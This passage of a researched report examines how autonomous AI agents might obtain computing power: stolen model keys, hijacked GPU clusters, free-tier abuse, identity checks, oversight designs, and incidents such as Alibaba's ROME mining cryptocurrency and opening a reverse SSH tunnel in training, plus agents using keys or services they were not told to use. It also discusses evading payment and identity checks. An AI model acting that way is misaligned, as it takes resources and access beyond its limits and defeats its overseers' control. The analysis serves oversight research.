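Whether an agent would show the same signs depends on what it used the machines for. The most obvious case is an agent that runs a large open-weight model on hijacked hardware. A model with a trillion parameters needs several expensive GPUs at once, so ordering them would look much like the start of a mining campaign and would produce a similar bill. The load might be less steady, since a model computes only when it is processing a request, but the tenant pays for the machines even when they are idle.

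An agent that runs only its control program on a hijacked server would show hardly any of these signs, because the program needs little processing power. Whoever runs the agent's model could still see the agent's calls to it.

Agents may also need to take less computing than miners. A miner has to use $53 worth of someone else's computing to make one dollar, while an agent can use the computing directly and would have to take only as much as it needs. The record of captured miners may therefore overstate how easy it would be to spot an agent that hijacked computing to finish one task.

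This assumes that the agent stops when it has enough. An agent that could always use more computing power would, like a miner, have reason to order everything the account allowed, because neither pays the bill. An agent might also mine cryptocurrency itself, as Alibaba's ROME did during its training, and then it would show the same signs as any other miner.

In the Amazon campaign, the attackers used stolen credentials from an unfamiliar place and made requests that the real owner never made. This behavior is unrelated to mining, so an agent that ordered machines with a stolen key could stand out in the same way, even if it ordered very few.

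Intruders who need little computing power have sometimes stayed for a long time. Google Cloud describes an Iran-linked group that kept its access to one victim for more than two years and took nearly a terabyte of data. Another group, linked to China, collected source code and went unnoticed for at least 18 months. An agent that used a captured machine mainly for its place in the network would resemble these spies more than the miners.

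## Stolen model accounts and hijacked GPU clusters

Cryptojackers earn very little from the computing power they steal. Since about 2023, other thieves have been stealing AI capacity. Some use a stranger's account to send requests to a model hosted by its developer or a cloud provider. Others break into GPU clusters, which could run an open-weight model without the developer's involvement.

### LLMjacking

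Sysdig coined the word LLMjacking in May 2024 for the theft of access to large language models (LLMs). *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) described the case that prompted the term. Intruders broke into a web server through a known software flaw and took the credentials for a cloud account. They then tried to use Anthropic's Claude models through the victim's account at Amazon. Their script could test credentials for ten AI services, including those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. These tests only checked what each credential allowed and how high its quota was.

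The intruders apparently planned to sell the access. They used a proxy, a program that passes customers' requests to a pool of stolen accounts without revealing the credentials. The thief charges customers for model use that the account owners pay for.

Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) counted more than 85,000 requests made with stolen access to Amazon's model service over several months, including 61,000 within three hours on 11 July 2024. About 95% of the content was role play. One user, apparently a student at a Russian university, wanted help with a graduation project about a chatbot for timetables and grades. Another wanted a perfect score in a puzzle. Sysdig could read only the less careful thieves' prompts, so this sample may understate more serious uses.

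By then thieves were also turning on models that the account's owner had never enabled. Amazon required customers to request access to each model, but Brucato had already called such requests a "speed bump" rather than a security measure. An AI agent with a credential that carried enough permissions could probably make the request too.

### What the victims paid

Brucato estimated that LLMjacking could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. The figure assumes that a thief uses Claude 2 up to the standard quota in four of Amazon's regions. Providers charge by the token, a word or part of a word, and the average price was $0.016 per 1,000 tokens:

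500,000 tokens per minute × $0.016 per 1,000 tokens × 1,440 minutes × 4 regions = $46,080 a day.

This figure is a worst-case estimate. In September 2024, Sysdig raised it to over $100,000 a day if the thief used the more expensive Claude 3 Opus. Later that year, Sysdig reported that one actual victim owed $30,000 after three hours, a rate of $240,000 a day.

The largest bill in the more recent cases went to three developers in Mexico who normally spent $180 a month on Google's Gemini models. In February 2026, a thief ran up $82,314.44 in charges in 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*. Maruccia reported in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that Google had not offered to reduce the bill. Both articles rely on a Reddit post by one of the developers.

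Other victims have reported similar cases on Google's developer forum. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, someone whose family runs a tyre shop in Brazil described a $14,000 bill from June 2026. The family had created the key for Google Maps, but it had also come to work for Gemini. In *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*, another business owner reported £14,500 of Gemini use in one day.

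The tyre shop's billing data took ten hours to appear. In that time, a thief spending at the rate of Sysdig's $30,000 case could use $100,000 worth of a model, if the account's quota allowed it. The victim would see no sign of this on their own machines, because the model runs on the provider's hardware. ADMIN Magazine's *Sysdig Report Highlights LLMjacking and Other Security Threats* contrasts this with cryptocurrency mining, which is fairly easy to spot from processor use.

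### Microsoft and Storm-2139

Microsoft's legal action against a group it calls Storm-2139 is the best-documented response to LLMjacking. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. In late July 2024 it discovered that someone was using customers' keys to generate illicit content, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. The group had collected the keys from public websites. In December Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a Virginia court.

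Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) named four alleged developers of the group's tools, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft, "creators" wrote software to bypass the models' safeguards, "providers" adapted and sold it, often at several price levels, and "users" made sexual images, many of celebrities.

A court let Microsoft seize a website that the group depended on. Members then posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers online, and several suspected members emailed the lawyers to blame others. One email described a proxy with more than 3,500 users and theft that might total millions of dollars, but the sender may have had reasons to exaggerate.

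Microsoft needed a court to act against the website, but it could cancel the stolen access itself. teiss' *Microsoft sues cybercriminals for breaching Azure OpenAI platform* reported that it did. Microsoft could do this only for its own service, and there was evidence that the group had also targeted OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google. Each of those companies would have had to find and cancel its own stolen keys.

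### Resellers and their customers' agents

The trade has since become more organized. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, recorded 35,000 attack sessions on decoy AI servers in December 2025 and January 2026. They traced the campaign to a marketplace that resold access to more than 30 model providers at reduced prices. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* explains that one part of the operation searched the internet for unprotected AI servers, another tested them, and the marketplace sold the access. The session count indicates how intensively the thieves searched for servers, but doesn't show how much they stole.

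Resold access can cost far less than the official price. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reports that one reseller charged $0.053 per million input tokens for the open-weight model GLM, about a twentieth of the official price of $1.12. A reseller who paid the official price couldn't stay in business at that rate, but the article doesn't establish where this reseller's capacity came from.

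On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the agency attributed the attackers' low costs to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The remark doesn't separate open models from resellers, so it doesn't show how much attackers depend on resold access.

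The NCSC also found the attacks noisy and easy to detect, though future tools may be quieter (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). But the noise is on the network under attack, and the company billed for the attackers' use of its model key may be on a different network.

Some of these agents already run on stolen inference. Pogorelec describes a hacking agent for sale on a criminal forum. The buyer supplies stolen keys, a spending limit and a list of targets. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, which the security company Bitsight could not verify. Zenity's *Bring Your Own Agent* reports that three operators connected their agents to decoy model servers run by another security company between March and May 2026. Two of the agents were autonomous hacking tools, and the third was OpenAI's coding agent Codex, with instructions meant to suppress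 its refusals.

In June 2026, Sysdig observed a longer case in which an operator ran a hacking agent on a model server that its owner had left open to the internet. The first session lasted about eight and a half hours, and the agent returned two days later. The operator was still developing the tool and testing it on a commercial practice range, so Sysdig could not tell whether the purpose was criminal or research on someone else's hardware.

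In all these cases a person chose the stolen model and connected the agent to it, so none of them is an example of an agent deciding to steal inference. But they show that an agent can work for hours on a model whose owner never agreed to supply it.

### ShadowRay

Ray is open-source software that spreads AI work over a cluster of machines. Its developers intend it only for closed, trusted networks, so it runs jobs for anyone who can reach it. Many users connect it to the internet anyway. The developers dispute that this open access is a flaw, and no update removes it.

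The security company Oligo gave the name ShadowRay to attacks on these open clusters and disclosed the first campaign in March 2024. That campaign had been running since September 2023, according to OffSeq's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Unpatched Ray Flaw to Build Self-Spreading GPU Cryptomining Botnet*. The attackers mined cryptocurrency, stole credentials and copied data from running AI programs.

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign by different attackers, which Oligo discovered in early November 2025. The attackers mostly mined Monero, but their software could also steal data and launch DDoS attacks. It used captured clusters to find and infect others, and a language model had apparently written some of the code. The attackers distributed the software through the code-hosting site GitLab, which removed their account on 5 November. By 10 November they were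 using GitHub instead. GitHub took down their page on 17 November, and they opened another the same day.

The number of Ray servers open to the internet grew from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign to more than 230,000 in November 2025. Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed only that "a portion" of these were vulnerable or already compromised, and some were decoys. They do not say how many servers were hijacked in the second campaign.

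The duration is uncertain too. The second campaign may have begun in September 2024, 14 months before Oligo published its findings. The attackers kept finding clusters during the campaign, but they may have held each one only briefly. On one cluster, Oligo saw a connection that had been open for 22 hours.

Some of the captured hardware was valuable. One cluster had 1,000 gigabytes of memory, and others had Nvidia A100s, data-centre GPUs that rent for $3 to $4 an hour each. But the attackers were not very selective. Some of their software looked for machines with at least four processors, and later at least eight, which ordinary servers have. Several groups competed for the same machines and shut down each other's miners.

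### What a strong open-weight model requires

A thief who wanted to run a language model would have to be much choosier about hardware. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model needs at least 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold its 1,000 gigabytes of parameters, also called weights. Storing each parameter in half a byte cuts the total to 500 gigabytes, which needs at least 7 GPUs, but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

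The table compares these GPUs with the machines that criminals more often capture. The virtual machine is a hypothetical example with 32 gigabytes of memory and no GPU, and the camera has 100 megabytes free.

| Hijacked machine | Memory for weights | Number needed at one byte | Number needed at half a byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre GPU | 80 GB | 13 | 7 |
| Ordinary virtual machine | 32 GB | 32 | 16 |
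| Camera in a botnet | 0.1 GB | 10,000 | 5,000 |

Thirty-two virtual machines is far fewer than the Amazon cryptojackers of November 2025 tried to order, but they would run the model slowly. To produce each token, a model that uses all its parameters has to read all 1,000 gigabytes from memory. An 80-gigabyte A100 reads about 2,000 gigabytes a second, so a chain of A100s working one after another would take half a second per token. If each virtual machine reads 50 gigabytes a second, a chain of them would take 20 seconds per token, or nearly three hours for a 500-token answer. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which speeds up both chains, but the GPUs would still be about 40 times faster.

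The ShadowRay cluster with 1,000 gigabytes of memory has the same problem if that figure refers to ordinary memory, as it seems to. The weights would also fill all of that memory.

GPU servers commonly hold eight GPUs, so seven GPUs fit in one server, but 13 need two servers with a fast connection between them. At $3 to $4 an hour each, 13 GPUs cost between $936 and $1,248 a day. A thief could instead run a smaller, less capable model on a single 80-gigabyte GPU, which can hold roughly 70 billion parameters at one byte each and still have some working memory.

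### Which theft could sustain an agent

A stolen model account is enough for an agent's thinking, because the agent's control program can use it to call any model available to the account's owner.

An agent running on a stolen account might not cost the owner much. If it took 1,000 steps a day and read 100,000 tokens at each step, it would read 100 million tokens a day, which would cost $112 at GLM's official price. Output would cost extra, and the strongest closed models are more expensive, but the total would still be far below $46,000. A company that already spends thousands of dollars a day on models might not notice. By contrast, the victims in Mexico and Brazil had small bills to begin with, and the thieves used as much as they could.

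An agent using a stolen account depends on the provider, which handles every request and can cancel the key. If a thousand copies of the agent share one key, cancelling it stops them all at once. A reseller with a large pool of keys can replace a cancelled one, so an agent that buys access from a reseller might hardly be interrupted. But if the model's developer learned to recognize the agent's requests, it could refuse them whichever key they came with.

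Model servers left open to the internet avoid this problem, because the agent needs no account and the model's developer can't shut them down. Only the server's owner or host can. But the agent has to use whatever model the owner installed and share it with anyone else who finds the server. The server might also be a decoy. Much of what is known about these thefts comes from servers that security companies were monitoring.

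A hijacked GPU cluster would give an agent the most independence, because it could run any open-weight model it chose. But there are far fewer suitable clusters than ordinary servers, and their owners have good reason to watch them. Someone paying $1,000 a day for GPUs presumably wants to use them, and will notice that their own work has slowed down. Still, many owners seem not to watch closely enough, since the second ShadowRay campaign may have gone on for more than a year.

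Even so, a miner can keep running on a poorly guarded cluster more easily than a large model can. If the owner takes back one of 13 GPUs, a miner loses a thirteenth of its income, but a model that needs all 13 stops working until the agent finds a replacement. A rival thief could stop the model the same way.

Human criminals who want model access that nobody can revoke can more easily use open-weight models. Pogorelec notes that anyone can run these on rented servers, where no model provider checks requests or bans accounts. Mentions of open-weight models rose sharply in the forums that Bitsight studied from February to August 2026.

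## Renting compute through free tiers, payments and identity checks

An agent can also rent a server as an ordinary customer, which requires passing the provider's sign-up checks. These exist mainly to make sure that somebody pays. Requirements vary by provider but commonly include a payment method, a phone number, identity documents and, for GPUs, a quota review.

### What each check establishes

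The provider usually tests a new payment card with a small charge, which it then cancels. A successful charge shows that the card works and that a bank issued it. The bank has normally checked its customer's identity, so the provider gets some benefit from that check. But the test can't show that the person signing up is the cardholder. If the card is stolen, the provider may not find out until the owner reads a statement and complains.

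For the phone check, the provider sends a code to a number and asks the customer to type it in. This shows that the customer can read messages sent to that number at that moment, but very little about who the customer is. The check is more useful for limiting how many accounts a customer can open. If a provider accepts each number only once, anyone who wants a thousand accounts needs a thousand numbers.

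Identity documents link an account to a person or company within a court's jurisdiction. A person may have to show a passport and take a live photo, while a company gives its registration details and perhaps the names of its owners. Providers ask for documents less often because checking them costs money and puts off honest customers. The check also shows only who opened the account. An engineer can pass it and then give the account's key to an agent, which is legal and ordinary.

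Providers conduct a quota review when a customer asks for more GPUs than a new account allows. They may look at the customer's payment history and ask what the machines are for. A good history and a good answer show that the customer can probably pay and has a plausible use for the machines, but they don't prove the customer's identity. Someone who wants one small virtual machine may never face this review.

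The first three checks happen when an account is opened. An agent that uses an existing account, whether its operator's or a stolen one, would normally face only the quota review.

### PurpleUrchin's free accounts

Many providers give away a little computing power, hoping some users will later pay for more. These free tiers often have the weakest checks because providers have no bill to collect.

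In October 2022 Sysdig described a group that mined cryptocurrency on free accounts, and named the campaign PurpleUrchin. Sysdig had found more than 30 accounts at the code-hosting site GitHub, 2,000 at Heroku, which runs web applications, and 900 at Buddy, which tests and publishes software. In January 2023 the security company Palo Alto Networks put the full campaign at more than 130,000 accounts across several providers. By automating sign-ups, the group was opening three to five GitHub accounts every minute at its peak in November 2022.

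Each account was worth very little. Sysdig estimated that a free account cost GitHub $15 a month and the other providers $7 to $10. At those rates, the accounts in its first report cost the providers about $21,000 to $29,000 a month if the group used all of them fully. Sysdig also estimated that mining one Monero coin this way would cost the providers over $100,000, about nine times its median estimate for mining one on Amazon's virtual machines.

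The group also used paid services and left without paying. Palo Alto Networks found one unpaid balance of $190 and suspected that others were larger.

Heroku stopped offering free plans on 28 November 2022. It had announced this in August, before Sysdig's report, and blamed fraud and abuse in general rather than this group. GitLab, a competitor of GitHub, had already responded to miners in 2021 by requiring new free users to provide a payment card before running programs on its shared machines. GitHub kept its free tier. A card requirement doesn't prove who the customer is, but it makes it much harder for one person to open many accounts.

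Free accounts typically come with small processors and no GPU, so they would be poorly suited to running a large model. But one account might be enough to run an agent's control program, and it would attract far less attention than PurpleUrchin's thousands.

### The American proposal of January 2024

American law does not generally require cloud providers to verify their customers' identities. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) would have required it for foreign customers. KYC stands for "know your customer", the banking term for identity checks. The proposal covered every American company that rents out basic computing power, and it applied to free trials.

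Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider would have had to obtain the customer's name, address, email address, phone number and means of payment, and the places from which the customer would use the service. It would also have had to record the internet addresses from which the customer managed the account, then verify the customer's identity using documents or another method. If the customer was a company, the provider would have had to do the same for its "beneficial owners", the individuals who own at least 25% of it or exercise substantial control over it. The provider would have needed procedures for when to restrict an account, watch it more closely, close it or refuse to open it if it still had doubts about the customer's identity. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had the same duties.

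None of this became law. The consultation closed on 29 April 2024, and two years later Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* (2024) still listed the government as processing the responses. In January 2025 President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders the proposal was based on.

Even if the proposal had become law, it would have revealed an agent only indirectly. The customer had to be an individual or an organization, so the provider would have identified whoever signed the contract. If an agent had paid a freelancer in Portugal to open an account, the provider would have had the freelancer's verified name and a record of the addresses used to manage the account, and the police could have begun an investigation with those. If the freelancer had been American, the rule would have stopped applying once the provider confirmed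 the freelancer's status.

The proposal's definition of a beneficial owner covers individuals, and the proposal defines an individual as a natural person, which leaves out AI agents. A company could follow an agent's instructions in everything it did and still give a complete and truthful list of its beneficial owners without mentioning the agent.

### The chip rule of November 2026

The rule now in force is meant to close a route by which Chinese companies could rent advanced American chips in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The United States restricts exports of these chips to China, but since 2009 the bureau had taken the view that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule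 on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the centre will supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. A data centre that later starts supplying such companies also needs a licence, and centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get one. Recommendation systems used by online shops and social media are exempt.

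"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). TPP measures how fast a chip calculates, adjusted for the precision of the numbers it works with. Data centres that are networked to work as one count together. In an earlier rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security placed the H200, a powerful Nvidia GPU, below 21,000 TPP. The threshold therefore corresponds to at least

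12,000,000 ÷ 21,000 ≈ 571 GPUs,

or about 72 servers with eight GPUs each. A single such server has less than 168,000 TPP, or 1.4% of the threshold.

The table shows how the two rules would treat an agent that rents through different customers. The last two rows assume that the data centre is abroad and has no other customers from the listed countries.

| Customer that signs the contract | 2024 proposal (never in force) | 2026 rule (in force) |
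|---|---|---|
| American company with American owners | Exempt once the provider has confirmed this | Not covered |
| Portuguese freelancer | Provider verifies the freelancer | Not covered |
| Chinese company renting one eight-GPU server from an American provider | Provider verifies the company and its owners | Far below the threshold |
| Chinese company renting 80 such servers, each close to 168,000 TPP, from an American provider | Provider verifies the company and its owners | Licence required |

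The 2026 rule could still expose an agent by accident. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres to perform "robust due diligence" on customers, including any direct or indirect control from the listed countries. A data centre that takes this seriously will ask more customers who really owns them, and some front companies may fail these checks. But the checks are meant to find out which country the owner is in, so an agent that rented through a genuine company in Ohio would pass.

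### Agents as lawful buyers

People can already let agents spend money for them, and companies are building payment systems for this. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) discusses two. AP2 is a payment protocol that uses signed mandates, which are digital records of what the buyer has authorized, with signatures that others can check. When the agent places an order, the mandates tie the order to the payment, and a receipt completes the record. UCP covers more of the shopping process, including finding out what a seller offers, checking out, tracking an order and linking the buyer's identity.

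A signed mandate is more useful to an investigator than a card number because it records what somebody agreed to as well as who paid. It also lets an honest customer set a limit when an agent rents a server for them, and it gives the seller evidence that the order was authorized.

But a valid payment doesn't show what the purchased resource can do. Zhu and Wang give the example of an agent whose task allows it to spend twenty dollars on one isolated compute instance, a rented machine that can only read data. The agent orders it, the price is right, the mandate is valid and the provider confirms delivery. However, the machine arrives with an administrator's credential and can act on outside networks, so the agent gains powers that nobody meant to give it even though every check on the purchase passed.

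Checking the purchase more carefully wouldn't help either, because two orders can produce identical records but deliver machines with different capabilities. A monitor that checks only the records must treat both orders the same way, so it will either let the dangerous machine through or block the harmless one.

### Quarantine until checked

Zhu and Wang would quarantine everything an agent acquires until a separate system has determined what it can do. The agent first proposes an acquisition. The system reserves the money or other resources, sends the order and puts whatever comes back into a vault that the agent can't open. A program called a resolver then determines the new resource's actual powers from the provider's authenticated records. If the records leave something important unclear, the resolver either treats the resource as having the greatest powers consistent with them or rejects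 it. The system decides whether to activate the resource only after this check.

Activation still doesn't give the agent the raw credential. The agent gets a reference to the resource, and a broker carries out the agent's requests, checking each protected action first.

The customer's limits apply to everything the agent holds, taken together. Let *H* be the network of active resources, including how the agent got each of them, and let Φ(*H*) be true if that network is acceptable. Zhu and Wang require Φ to be "downward closed":

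if Φ(*H*₂) is true and *H*₁ is a reduced version of *H*₂, then Φ(*H*₁) is true.

An agent can therefore never break the rules by giving up a resource or accepting narrower powers over it. The rules can still restrict combinations of powers. For example, a customer might let an agent read sensitive data or publish to the outside world, but not both. A system that checked each power separately would wrongly approve both.

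The same approach deals with a small version of PurpleUrchin, in which an agent with permission to run one worker program signs up for four free ones under four names. A budget limit has no effect because the agent has spent nothing. Zhu and Wang's system traces the names to one controller, counts the workers together and refuses the second worker. If a provider refunds a payment but leaves the credential working, the system still counts the resource towards the agent's limits.

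In tests covering five kinds of resource, the system's rules accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. A separate checker caught all 89 attempts to tamper with the records. The researchers also connected the system to Docker, a common program for running containers, and tested two harmless cases and 16 unsafe ones. The harmless cases went through, and none of the unsafe ones led to an unauthorized request to start a container.

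Those perfect scores show only that the rules work as intended on cases the researchers wrote and registered themselves. A capable agent with a week to look for a way around the system would be a much harder test.

Zhu and Wang also prove eight safety properties, including that an agent can't exceed its limits by splitting a purchase into pieces. The proofs rest on eleven assumptions. The first is by far the most demanding, since it requires every acquisition and every protected action to go through the broker. Others are that the provider's records are authentic, that the system can trace every alias to its real controller, and that the provider can reliably report what happened to an order.

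A company that runs its own agents could satisfy much of this, but it might have trouble getting the information it needs. Zhu and Wang audited five outside sources, divided into 32 units, and found that no unit supplied everything the system would need to activate a resource.

The first assumption also limits which agents the design can restrain. It can restrain an agent that buys more than it should through the channel its operator provides, but not one that opens an account elsewhere with money the broker has no record of.

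### The dispute over paid compute

Writers on AI risk disagree about how easy it would be to stop such an agent from renting computers. Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, treats the ability to pay for GPUs as one of the main factors in whether an AI can spread by itself. If a GPU costs a dollar an hour and an agent steadily earns more than that, it can save up for a second GPU, copy itself there and repeat the process. The number of copies could grow exponentially at first, though Segerie expects it to level off.

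A strong model costs more to run than that. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the rent of an Nvidia A100 at $3 to $4 an hour in November 2025. A month has about 730 hours, so eight of them cost

8 GPUs × 730 hours × $3 to $4 = $17,520 to $23,360 a month.

Such a server has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, enough for a trillion-parameter model stored at half a byte per parameter. The agent would have to earn $24 to $32 an hour, day and night, to cover the rent. At the lower price, if it earned $6 an hour more than the rent, four hours of surplus would pay for the first hour of a second server. After that, its growth would depend less on money than on finding enough paid work and getting the quota for more GPUs.

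One side of the dispute argues that such an agent would be easiest to stop when it pays for computers. It might get money through crimes that are hard to prevent, but it would then have to spend that money through banks and companies that keep records. Running more copies would require larger orders, which would give more people a reason to ask who the customer is. Even one copy of a model with ten trillion parameters needs 5,000 gigabytes of memory at half a byte per parameter, which takes at least eight of these servers and costs $140,000 to $187,000 a month. A provider would probably want to know something about a new customer spending that much.

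A runaway agent may also struggle to pay for growth, because it has to sell its work in competition with AI services that people run openly. If competition pushes the price of that work down towards the cost of the computing, the agent will have little money left over.

The other side doubts that anyone could close every route. Companies in many countries rent out GPUs, and some ask for hardly any identification. One participant in an online debate reported renting three servers in a single week, each with eight of Nvidia's newer H100 GPUs, without an identity check. An agent could also pay people or companies to rent on its behalf, and spread small purchases across providers so that none saw the whole. The first example is a single anecdote, and providers have little reason to question a human customer who pays normally. The second is hypothetical. People who hold this view accept that the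 world could keep runaway agents away from most GPUs, and they don't expect such agents to rival a well-funded company. They claim only that getting rid of the last copies might be very hard.

The two sides differ more in tone than in substance. Tracking payments and GPU orders looks like a good way to limit a runaway agent's growth, since every extra server adds to a bill that somebody can trace. It looks much less promising for finding a single copy, because $20,000 a month is an unremarkable cloud bill for a small software company, and the usual sign-up checks don't show whether a person or an agent will control the account.

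A single agent might not need to rent GPUs. Reading 100 million tokens a day with GLM costs $112 a day, or about $3,400 a month, not counting output. That is about a fifth of the rent for the eight-GPU server at the lower price. An agent with legally obtained money would probably do better to buy inference, though the seller could cut off its access.

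## Alibaba's ROME and other agents that used capacity or systems not meant for them

In the thefts described so far, a person decided to take the computing power, even when an AI agent did some of the work. Since December 2025, AI developers have also reported agents that used machines, accounts and websites in ways nobody asked for. Most of the evidence comes from the companies that built or ran the agents.

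### The firewall alerts at Alibaba

ROME is a coding agent that a joint team at the Chinese company Alibaba trained on Alibaba's own cloud. Its model has 30 billion parameters and uses roughly 3 billion at a time, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*. *Let It Flow*, the team's long technical paper, describes the incident in two paragraphs. The team published it in December 2025 and revised it in January 2026.

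Part of ROME's training was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug, by running commands in a sandbox and reading the results. A program then scores the attempt, usually by testing the code, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The team's system could run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once, too many for people to watch.

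Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised a burst of alerts about traffic from the training servers. Some of the traffic was attempting to reach other machines on the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an outside intruder or a mistake in its network settings. An intruder was plausible because criminals often mine cryptocurrency on other people's cloud servers.

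But the alerts kept returning at irregular times over several training runs. The team compared the alert times with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular task attempts in which ROME was calling tools and running code. In the model's logs, the team saw ROME start the steps that led to the traffic. These steps weren't requested in the task prompts or needed to complete the tasks.

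The team singled out two actions. ROME mined cryptocurrency on GPUs the team had set aside for training. It also opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, which could have let someone at that address control the machine.

In response, the team reviewed the logs of the whole data set and sorted the unsafe behaviour into three groups: harmful actions, breaches of the limits people had set, and dishonesty or concealment. It then created training tasks with hidden traps, such as a coding task designed to lead the agent to change protected system files as a shortcut. The team paired these tasks with examples of safe behaviour and trained ROME on them. Its account of the incident doesn't say how often the unsafe behaviour occurred before or after this training.

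### Did ROME do it?

The team published its conclusions without the logs behind them. It didn't name the currency, say how many GPUs were mining or for how long, or estimate the cost. It also didn't say who controlled the outside address or where the coins went. The paper describes a component that limits each sandbox's outgoing traffic, but the team didn't explain why that component failed to stop the tunnel.

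Some readers doubted that ROME was responsible. In a discussion that sfv started on the forum LessWrong, one participant suggested that ROME might have installed a malicious software package. Programmers and coding agents routinely install packages that strangers have published in public libraries, and the Amazon miners of November 2025 kept their program in one of these libraries. The participant also pointed out that the tunnel would be almost useless to an agent already running inside Alibaba Cloud, but very useful to an outside attacker who wanted to look around.

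The match between the alerts and ROME's tool calls can't rule out that a package ROME installed did the mining. If ROME ran an installation command and the package then started mining, the alerts would still coincide with a tool call, and the logs would still show that ROME had started the steps that led to the traffic. The team drew its coding tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories, and one malicious package among their dependencies would be enough.

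On the other hand, the team had the logs and would presumably have recognized an ordinary installation command. They wrote that the agent "established and used" the tunnel, which doesn't sound like a package opening it automatically. Their explanation seems somewhat more likely, but outsiders can't verify it.

Two details could settle whether ROME or an installed package started the mining. If all the affected tasks installed the same package, the package probably started it, but if the tasks had nothing in common, ROME probably acted by itself. Identifying the wallet that received the coins would also help, because a package would come with its author's wallet, while an agent mining on its own initiative would have to create a wallet or copy an address.

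### Why would an agent mine cryptocurrency?

Even if ROME acted on its own, its reason is unknown. The team called the mining and the tunnel "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. The word "instrumental" recalls Bostrom's argument that extra resources help with almost any goal, but that argument doesn't explain the mining well. Mining took GPUs away from the training, and a program that tests a bug fix doesn't reward mining cryptocurrency. Mining would also have been a poor way to raise money for more computing, because it earns much less than the computing costs.

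The model may simply have seen commands for mining and tunneling in its training text and sometimes reproduced them while trying things out. Reinforcement learning depends on some variation of this kind. The team hasn't published anything that would test this explanation either.

Several news reports claimed more than the team did. Oramas (2026), in *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training*, wrote that ROME had apparently worked out that more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks. The team's account of the incident does not describe ROME reasoning this way.

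The headline of Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) is also overstated. The team said that the behaviour went beyond the intended sandbox, but not that ROME copied itself elsewhere or kept running after its tasks ended. Copying would have been feasible, since ROME's parameters take up only about 30 gigabytes at one byte each. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* has a similar headline and wrongly adds that the behaviour "wasn't seen in the training stage". It happened during training, and the team had written only that its first warning came from the firewall and not from its graphs of the model's progress.

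ROME diverted capacity it already had, which is one of the four routes to more capacity. The team had provided the GPUs for training, and there is no sign that another Alibaba customer lost a machine or got a bill. The attempts to reach internal machines could have led to something worse, but the team didn't report that any succeeded. ROME gained compute, and the tunnel could also have given somebody lasting access, though the team didn't say how long it stayed open.

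### Agents that ran out of credit

Claude Opus 4.6 had a much clearer reason to look for more capacity. In a case Robert Wiblin described in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), the agent had been told to use a GPT-3.5 account, which ran out of credit. To finish the task, it used a free model it found online, which gave it compute in the form of inference. Wiblin didn't say who noticed this. Nothing in his description suggests that the free service was closed to the public, so the agent seems to have broken only its instructions.

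A user of OpenAI's coding agent Codex reported a more expensive case on the company's forum in *My codex session hit its subscription limit*. In July 2026, an agent reached the limit of the user's monthly subscription, then wrote a program that called the model through the user's pay-as-you-go account, which cost $453 in one day. The account's key was in the agent's working folder because another application needed it. The agent again gained inference, apparently to continue its work, and it was the user who noticed. This is one person's account, and the user accepts some of the blame for trusting the agent too readily.

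METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR found 18 of them in its own tests and 24 in public documents, mostly Anthropic's, and companies shared the other two anonymously. In 25 cases the agent both overstepped its task and tried to hide something. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all of them.

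This conclusion has the same weakness as the figures on captured miners. METR could list only incidents that somebody had already caught, and it says it can't rule out much more severe ones that companies missed or didn't report.

### OpenAI's long-running model

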